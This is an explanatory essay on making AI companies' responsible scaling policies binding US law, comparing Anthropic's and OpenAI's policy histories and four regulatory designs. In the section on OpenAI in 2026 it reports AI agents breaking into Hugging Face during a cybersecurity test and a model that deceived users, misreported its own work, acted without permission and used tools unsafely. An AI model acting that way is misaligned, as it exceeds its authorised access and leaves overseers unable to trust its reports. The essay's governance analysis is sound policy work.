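# Turning Responsible Scaling Policies into Lasting US Law on Short Timelines

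## Responsible scaling policies and what it would take to make them law

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company that builds advanced AI models states which dangerous abilities it will test them for, which safeguards it will add if the tests find those abilities, and when it will hold a model back because the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had such policies, under various names.

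The policies are voluntary. Each company writes its own, decides what it means and can change it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to write, publish and follow such a document, known in law as a frontier AI framework. There is no federal equivalent yet, only a voluntary White House accord and a bill still under revision in Congress. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the United States can turn the promises into law that is enforced, lasts and takes effect before the AI systems it targets arrive.

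### How an RSP works

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that went by the name ARC Evals at the time. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, and listed five things a good RSP should contain:

- Limits: the findings about a model that would make it unsafe to go on scaling, that is, building more capable systems. The usual name for such a limit is now a capability threshold.
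- Protections: the safeguards a company needs in order to contain the risk at that level.
- Evaluation: tests that catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response: a readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and the protections cannot catch up quickly.
- Accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the company is doing all this, and a brake on rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

METR illustrated the logic with a bioweapons example. Suppose a model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. Its developer would need to be confident that no user could get that help from it, and that nobody could steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run without any safeguards). If the developer could not be confident of preventing misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. If it could not be confident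 of preventing theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no further models with such abilities until its security improved. An RSP can therefore contain two kinds of halt, one on release and one on development, and the second is a far greater burden on a company.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve policies. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve.

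For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in force, sets a threshold for AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The corresponding safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections, include classifiers (separate models that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security measures. Anthropic says it will keep these protections at least as strong as they are now.

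That threshold has no number, so Anthropic's own employees currently judge what "significantly help" means. Most of the other policies also depend on the company's judgment, though xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on benchmark scores.

The three policies that matter most for US law are these:

- Anthropic's RSP, in force since 8 July 2026, pairs each threshold with the company's own plan and with a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry.
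- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has two levels: a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which stood at version 3.0 in December 2025, has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for machine-learning research and for misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

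A promise to hold back set RSPs apart from ordinary statements of good intent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, Anthropic said perhaps the most notable part of its policy was a commitment to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic has since narrowed that commitment, which now depends largely on what its competitors do.

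### Why the policies' own authors want law

METR's 2023 post describes RSPs as a first step that companies could take voluntarily, and rejects the idea that they could replace regulation. METR strengthened that passage a month later because readers worried it might be taken to mean the opposite. The argument for starting with voluntary policies was that companies could adopt them within months and find out which tests and safeguards worked. Regulators could later use the tested procedures and hire people with experience.

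One company's promise does not bind its competitors. METR recognized in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones continued, and suggested an escape clause. A company could keep scaling if the danger from its rivals was unacceptable and it had exhausted every other remedy, including pushing hard for regulation, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused and the rest did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the current policy, Anthropic concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

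The strongest reason to want a statute is that a duty on every large developer at once removes the excuse that a rival would have gone ahead anyway. But that duty would apply only to companies within reach of US law, and Anthropic's chief executive still cites the risk of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as a reason not to stop development altogether.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems), and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The first three resemble a responsible scaling policy with outside checks added. The last two would restrict how fast companies develop AI, whether or not any particular model had failed a test.

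The main argument against writing all this into law is that the science is not ready. METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real dangers without constant false alarms. Anthropic has adjusted its threshold for automated AI research twice since the February rewrite, in April and July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Congress had copied Anthropic's 2023 policy into a statute, companies would still be bound to a threshold for self-replicating AI that Anthropic downgraded a year later, after deciding that those abilities did not call for the stronger safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

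California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds. Because the law sets no thresholds of its own, the framework can keep up with the science, but the company still decides what goes in it.

A company can keep its RSP separate from the document it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, partly because its RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in a looser sense than the statute. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for a similar purpose, but describes its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation and as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's two documents as proof that a company will, if necessary,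 write one version for the law and another "for real". That is a little harsh, since a company has ordinary legal reasons to match a statute's definitions closely. But he is right that a law of this type binds a company to what it puts in the legal document, and that a stronger promise made elsewhere can stay voluntary, as it was in 2023.

### The legal instruments, and who can undo them

Five kinds of legal instrument could establish such a rule in the United States. They differ in who can make them and, more importantly here, who can undo them.

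| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State statute | A state legislature, normally with the governor's signature | The legislature; in some states the voters; Congress, by preemption; the courts |
| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | A later Congress, by the same route; the courts, if it is unconstitutional |
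| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power that Congress gave it | The agency, by making a new rule; Congress; the courts |
| Executive order | The president | The president or any successor, at once; Congress, in many cases; the courts |
| Voluntary agreement | The companies, with or without the government | Any company that decides to leave |

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a federal floor, which is a minimum that lets states keep stricter rules, or a federal ceiling, which forbids states to go further. A ceiling that imposes few requirements of its own could leave the country with weaker rules than the three states have now. In his essay, Amodei favors a federal bill that is mainly a floor.

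A federal statute is the hardest of the five to get. Outside budget bills, the Senate generally needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. Repeal normally needs 60 votes too, which helps protect a statute once it passes. Even without repeal, an administration can decline to bring cases under the law, or Congress can underfund the responsible office.

Agency rules are attractive in this field because they are easier to revise as the science changes. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its final choice, and it must repeat that process to reverse a rule. But it can act only within the powers Congress has given it. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that stretched an old law to cover AI would risk losing in court. Congress can also cancel a recent rule with simple majorities in both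 chambers and the president's signature.

A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a later president can revoke it just as easily. An order directs federal departments. It cannot create duties for private companies unless a statute or the Constitution already gives the president that power, and it cannot by itself repeal a state law. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era statute, to make developers report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

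A voluntary agreement can be even quicker, and can cover things that no statute yet does. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which according to Amodei advocates embedded evaluators across the industry, is one example. Its basic weakness is the same as an RSP's, in that a company can abandon it, although a company may find it more awkward to back out of an agreement with the president than to change its own policy.

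### Enforced, durable and in time

Here, a rule is *enforced* if someone outside the company can detect a breach and penalize it. Anthropic's current policy partly provides for detection, through a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year, channels for staff to report violations, and outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. But it gives no outsider the power to fine Anthropic or stop a release. A law could easily have the opposite fault if it set heavy penalties but no inspector ever saw the test results. Thresholds that rest on judgment make enforcement harder still, since a prosecutor would have to show that the company's reading of its own words was wrong.

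A rule is *durable* if it survives elections, court challenges, a federal override and the company's own edits. RSPs are most vulnerable to the company's edits. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Under the current text, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in choosing directors. Regulators have no role in the process. Some of Anthropic's edits were clarifications that any sensible rule would have needed, so a durable rule can allow changes to its text as long as the company cannot loosen it on its own.

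Finally, a rule must arrive *in time*, meaning that its duties must apply before the systems they are written for exist. The date a law takes effect therefore matters more than the date it is signed, and a law that leaves its key details to later rules may have no practical effect for years. This matters most to people with short timelines, who expect AI that can do most AI research, or that exceeds people generally, within a few years.

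Anthropic's filings suggest that there may be little time to spare. Its policy sets a threshold for automated research, which is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years' progress happens in one. The doubling must plausibly be due in large part to AI doing the research, and must look likely to lead to further acceleration. If better algorithms and more computing power would ordinarily produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce a gain of about 81-fold (nine times nine).

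On 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said it had determined that it met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR, which had seen the unredacted version of an earlier risk report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the company's figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

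The determination is therefore a forecast, and outsiders cannot see enough of the evidence to check it. A forecast is still the right basis for a rule that has to take effect before progress speeds up, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already done. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger protections, including security against well-resourced attackers and safeguards that would hold even against a company's own chief executive. It also says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The policy therefore does not require even Anthropic to meet them in full, although Anthropic says it has already reached the threshold.

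## How far companies have kept to policies they can change themselves

If companies reliably kept their safety promises when doing so was expensive, there would be much less need for a law. So far the record is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause, which had never led to a pause. Seven months later OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in its own alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want.

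### The 2023 argument about where RSPs would lead

Researchers who feared an AI catastrophe were arguing about RSPs within weeks of the first policy's release. Many of them wanted a general pause in AI development, and they disagreed about whether RSPs would help lead to binding limits or take their place.

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, made the case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed the public support that pause campaigners were building, but thought they lacked a coherent policy and that RSPs gave them one. Under a good RSP, a developer may build a more capable model only if the current one passes certain tests. If it fails, development pauses until the conditions set out in the policy are met. Hubinger argued that once some companies had shown this was workable, governments could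 require it of the rest. He agreed that a moratorium or a licensing regime would also be welcome, and saw good RSPs as a necessary first step.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was more pessimistic. He thought the world might need decades of pauses, interrupted only by small increases in scale that carried negligible risk. No such pause was available, so he supported RSPs as a compromise that less worried people could accept. METR hoped that regulators would later adopt procedures that companies had already tried.

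Siméon Campos, the founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, thought RSPs were bad risk management. In industries such as nuclear power, an operator first states how much risk is tolerable, then derives thresholds and safeguards from that figure. RSPs started with the thresholds and never stated how much risk would remain, so a company could follow its policy fully and still run a risk that the public would reject. He thought that calling this "responsible scaling" would reassure officials and make them feel less need to legislate.

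Other critics expected policymakers to hear about an ideal policy, with named tests and fixed consequences, and assume that the published policies looked like that. A participant in the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's first version "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Another complaint was that some supporters of RSPs privately believed AI progress should already have stopped, and that by publicly endorsing something milder they made people who openly asked for a halt look like a fringe.

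The supporters turned out to be right about the form of the law. California, New York and Illinois now require a document derived from the RSP, and so does the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the Californian and European rules, and credits METR's proposal as one of its sources. These rules took more than two years to arrive, though, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary.

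The critics were more accurate about content. California's law lets each company set its own thresholds, so the supporters' central idea, an automatic halt after a failed test, is binding only as far as each company chooses to write it into its policy. It is hard to say whether RSPs also delayed stricter laws, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without them.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

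Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history of any, partly because the company publishes a log of its changes.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, including a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less frequent full testing; a general argument that a model is far from a threshold, in place of tests fixed in advance |
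| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more commitment to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders removed from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may consider pausing in other situations too; AI research threshold revised |
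| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer employees guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report |

The changes before 2026 mostly made the policy less specific, and Anthropic usually gave a sensible reason. For example, it extended the interval for retesting a model that was receiving improvements after its main training from three months to six, because the shorter interval had kept staff constantly running tests when they could have been designing better ones. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that the ASL-3 weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, so theft by a skilled insider mattered much less. That may well be correct,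 but the company made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standard, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it changed the policy because it had learned something or because it was about to miss a deadline.

The central promise, to pause if safeguards fell behind, remained in place through all of this. In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

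Version 3.0 replaced that with a plan for the company and a set of recommendations for the industry, for the competitive reasons given earlier. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
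- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether any of these situations applies. A company about to build the most powerful model in the world would therefore have no firm duty to stop unless it knew a good deal about its rivals' unreleased work.

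Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress and required a set of safeguards for AI that met it. In the 2026 rewrite, the corresponding safeguards are mostly recommendations to the industry, and the company's own plan consists of measures such as ambitious research projects on security and comprehensive logging of AI development. Less than nine months after the rewrite, perhaps sooner than it expected, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Under the 2025 policy, it would probably have had to show that the required safeguards were in place, invoke an exception, or rewrite the policy under much greater public scrutiny.

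Anthropic softened the change a little in April by adding a statement to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the two promises do not cover. This adds little that anyone could enforce, because a promise to consider something is nearly impossible to break.

The rewrite did add a duty to explain. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and give its reasons for thinking the benefits justify them. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These requirements constrain how Anthropic makes a decision but leave it free to decide either way.

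The revisions since February have made the policy stricter in some respects and probably looser in others. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could significantly help a moderately well-resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is stricter. But it now applies only if the AI can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which is probably a higher bar than significant help.

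The July change to the research threshold narrowed it in one respect. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without AI doing research, and AI brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the overall pace would not have risen above normal. That makes sense if the aim is to catch the start of runaway progress. Anthropic still declared four months later that it had met the threshold, which is some evidence against the most cynical view, that the company adjusts its definitions to avoid ever meeting a threshold. By then, however, meeting the research threshold had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy.

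After Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who had followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer thought any AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had compared the RSP to the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic could always change the text, and it followed its own procedure for doing so, so in that narrow sense it broke nothing. But a promise to stop is only useful if it still holds when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic gave this one up because it foresaw that situation.

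Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept, but warned that rivals might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Clauses for when a competitor moves first

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also had an exception for competitors. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Those versions still made pausing the default, whereas the current one requires a delay only if Anthropic knows something reassuring about its rivals.

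OpenAI has kept the older arrangement. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the shorter version in OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements".

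Meta got a similar result from how its February 2025 framework defined the most serious level, which a model reached only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that added little to what a rival had already released could therefore stay below that level, however dangerous it was.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since locking up a dangerous model protects hardly anyone once a similar one is freely available. But they let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's conditions limit this by requiring it to stay safer than the company it is reacting to and to tell the public about the change, though being safer than the worst developer is not a demanding test. OpenAI also makes all these judgments itself. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions and can do so without the internal safety group, although the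 board can reverse them.

Of all the weaknesses in the policies, this is the one that a single legal minimum for every domestic developer would address most directly.

### How much the documents commit companies to

The most detailed assessment of the policies comes from SaferAI, where Campos and five colleagues turned his 2023 complaint into a scoring system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scores twelve companies on each one, with supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for every score.

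Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Area | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
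| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse. Any large company knows how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, whereas testing for a capability that no model yet has is an unsolved scientific problem. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic, at 75 percent, was the only company to describe a risk officer's role in detail.

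Campos's original objection still holds. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing, and that some had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They concluded that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

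The low scores need careful interpretation because SaferAI developed the benchmark itself, drawing on industries with decades of accidents and regulation behind them. The scores rate written policies and don't directly measure conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, while a careless company with a carefully drafted one might score well. They also predate the rewrite of the highest-scoring policy. The wording still matters to anyone drafting a law, because a duty to follow a document that says "may consider" requires very little.

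In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had good security and chosen not to describe it. The result still shows how little the public can verify when a company has promised to act but not to report.

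### What OpenAI did in the summer of 2026

The best evidence that companies do keep to their policies comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was also finding signs that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the systems being monitored. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights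 AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber risk.

These steps were expensive, but it is less clear that they were the ones OpenAI had promised. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical capabilities. Eleven days later, it still described the update as future work and had resumed some Astra training under tighter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good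 enough for release.

A strict reader could call the August training a breach. OpenAI could answer that the rule applied only once it had confirmed the rating, or that the halt ended as soon as it had worked out which safeguards a Critical model needed. The text supports either view, and no outside body is responsible for deciding which is right. OpenAI itself decided how much of a halt was enough, in the only case where a company's own policy plainly provided for a halt to development.

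OpenAI's decision to scrap the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, is more impressive. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 28 September, in an article also published as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was more deceptive than the previous version and more prone to going ahead without asking permission. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up too easily, and judged that this one fell short of the company's standard. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model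 After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

A developer facing fierce competition gave up a more capable product just before its annual developer conference because of its own test results. This is evidence that voluntary standards are not only for show.

The example is limited evidence, however, because OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work, and another incident so soon after Hugging Face would have been very damaging. The political climate also made caution easier than usual. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* noted that Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk. The White House accord came the same month. A company might decide differently if it were behind its rivals and short of money.

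It is also unclear which promise OpenAI was keeping. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not for dishonesty or exceeding instructions. Those failings do affect whether safeguards are adequate for a model with dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had said that a model as capable as Astra needed a very high standard of alignment. But Jain referred to the company's bar for safety and alignment, which OpenAI had not published as a number or a test. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders would have struggled to identify a rule it had broken.

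State law might not have helped much either. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California can hold it to, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it describes its risk levels for loss of control, the category closest to what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, as largely exploratory.

A company also keeps the model when it cancels a release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI kept refining the underlying system and may use the results in later versions of GPT-6. Mint reported that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models the company had never planned to release.

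## Choosing which commitments the law should make binding

Drafters have to decide early whether the law will hold companies to their own written commitments or to a standard set by officials or outside experts. A law that enforces only the companies' commitments can pass quickly and will stay useful over time, but it lets each company decide how much is required of it. The law can demand more if officials or experts set the standard, but mistakes in it will then do more harm.

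### Four designs

There are roughly four ways to write such a law, listed here from weakest to strongest. A statute can combine them. The three state laws mostly use publish-and-follow.

| Design | What becomes illegal | Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow | Having no published framework, or departing from it | The company, when it writes the framework |
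| Minimum content | Falling below the regulator's list of required tests and safeguards | A regulator, in general rules written beforehand |
| Outside review | Releasing a model without a favorable assessment, or misleading the assessor | An independent assessor, for each model |
| Stop power | Training, using or selling a model after the government has forbidden it | A government agency, for each model |

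Publish-and-follow adds little cost for the leading developers because they already have policies. Their extra costs are mainly legal advice, record-keeping and the risk of a fine. The regulator needs little technical knowledge, because it only compares a company's actions with its published policy. But a company can comply without becoming any safer by writing down only what it already planned to do.

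A minimum-content law needs a regulator that understands the field well enough to say which tests and safeguards every framework must include, and to revise the list when the science changes. If the regulator chooses badly, every covered company has to adopt a useless measure. A company can also technically comply with a good rule by using a weak safeguard, such as a classifier that passes the official test but that skilled users get around within a day.

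Under outside review, an independent assessor examines a particular model and its actual safeguards. Amodei's outline for federal legislation includes a version of this. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed private firms would carry out the mandatory tests. Companies would have to share confidential information with outsiders and wait for the result, and few people are qualified to do the work. A company that chooses and pays its own assessor can shop around for a lenient one. It can also change the safeguards after the assessment. Checking only whether a company followed its own framework is much more limited, and amounts to publish-and-follow with better enforcement.

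Amodei's outline also includes government authority to block models deemed unsafe and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). The drawbacks are lost sales, delayed benefits to users and the chance that officials will abuse the power to favor one company over another. A company can avoid an order by not testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities or, if the power covers only releases, by keeping the model for its own use. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright, in which case nobody would judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

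The closest thing to a comparison of these options is a RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), which covers only security, one part of a framework. Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven American compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They rated mandatory government standards high on security achieved and likely compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on industry. They rated self-regulation low on both, with almost no burden. They rated industry-run certification only a little better than self-regulation, because companies could decline to take part and the standards might have to be weak to attract them.

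RAND's fourth option was for the government to buy AI only from developers that meet a standard. This would not need a new statute, but it would affect only companies that want to sell to the federal government. All these ratings are the researchers' judgments, because nobody has yet tried the options on AI developers.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that holding back American models is less likely to let China catch up than opponents of a stop power often suggest. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would also wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might hardly change. The argument is strongest for release delays.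 ChinaTalk expects limits on development itself, such as less computing power, to shrink the US lead, though probably not eliminate it.

### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer called Northgate has promised not to release any model that could significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon until two safeguards are in place: classifiers that block such help, and stronger protection for the model's weights. In March, Northgate's tests show that its new model has this capability. The safeguards are three months late and won't be ready until June. A rival has just released a similar model and is taking Northgate's customers.

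If the policy is purely voluntary, no official can make Northgate wait for the safeguards. It can release the model in March once its board approves a new version of the policy that drops the promise and the company posts it online. If the policy has a competitor clause like OpenAI's, Northgate may not need a new version. It risks bad publicity and some resignations, and it could face liability under ordinary consumer law if it told customers it was still keeping a promise it had dropped.

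Under publish-and-follow, a March release would be illegal while the promise stood, so Northgate changes the promise first. It publishes a version that requires the classifiers "as soon as practicable", gives the rival's release as the reason, and starts selling the model the next day. Unless the statute restricts such changes, Northgate has broken no law. But it has had to make the change publicly and give a reason that its staff, customers and legislators can read. A company that had hoped nobody would notice might wait until June instead.

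The statute could close most of this gap by imposing a 90-day delay on any change that loosens a safeguard, or by barring such a change from ever applying to a model the company has already begun to test. With a 90-day delay, Northgate would gain almost nothing by rewriting its framework, because the original safeguards would be ready at about the time the change took effect. A regulator would need the power to waive the delay, since companies sometimes have to correct a badly drawn threshold. The rule would not affect a competitor clause that was in the framework from the start, and it would give companies a reason to write looser frameworks to begin with, because they could not loosen them quickly later.

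A minimum-content law takes away some of Northgate's control over its framework, and how much depends on the wording. If the law requires every framework to "describe safeguards against biological misuse", Northgate's hasty rewrite complies. The law could instead bar companies from selling a model above the threshold unless it has classifiers that stop a stated share of attacks in a standard test. Northgate would then have to wait, or rush out a classifier that can pass that test and do little else. If Northgate runs its own tests, it could also reconsider whether the model crossed the threshold.

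The law also holds an American rival to the same minimum if it is large enough to be covered. If that rival falls short, Northgate can report it to the regulator instead of copying it. If the rival is foreign or too small, Northgate has as good an excuse for copying it as before.

Under outside review, Northgate gains nothing by rewriting its framework, because the assessor judges the safeguards themselves. Northgate might propose a compromise: until June, it would sell the model only to research institutions it has screened, and its staff would check any suspicious conversations. An assessor could reasonably accept that. But Northgate might also argue that the rival has already made the danger available to everybody, so another such model adds little. The statute should specify whether assessors can consider this argument, because the outcome may depend on it. If they can, the least careful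 developer will again set the standard for the others.

An agency with a stop power can order Northgate to wait until June. Northgate can go to court or ask a friendly politician to pressure the agency, but it cannot avoid the order by editing its own policy. If the order applied only to Northgate, it would lose three months of sales while its rival kept offering the same dangerous help, so the agency would have to act against the rival too. That is close to impossible if the rival has let people download its model's weights. The agency might also do nothing unless the statute requires it to act. And if the order covers only release, Northgate can keep using the model internally, with weights it has admitted it cannot yet protect.

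### Whether publish-and-follow rewards vague promises

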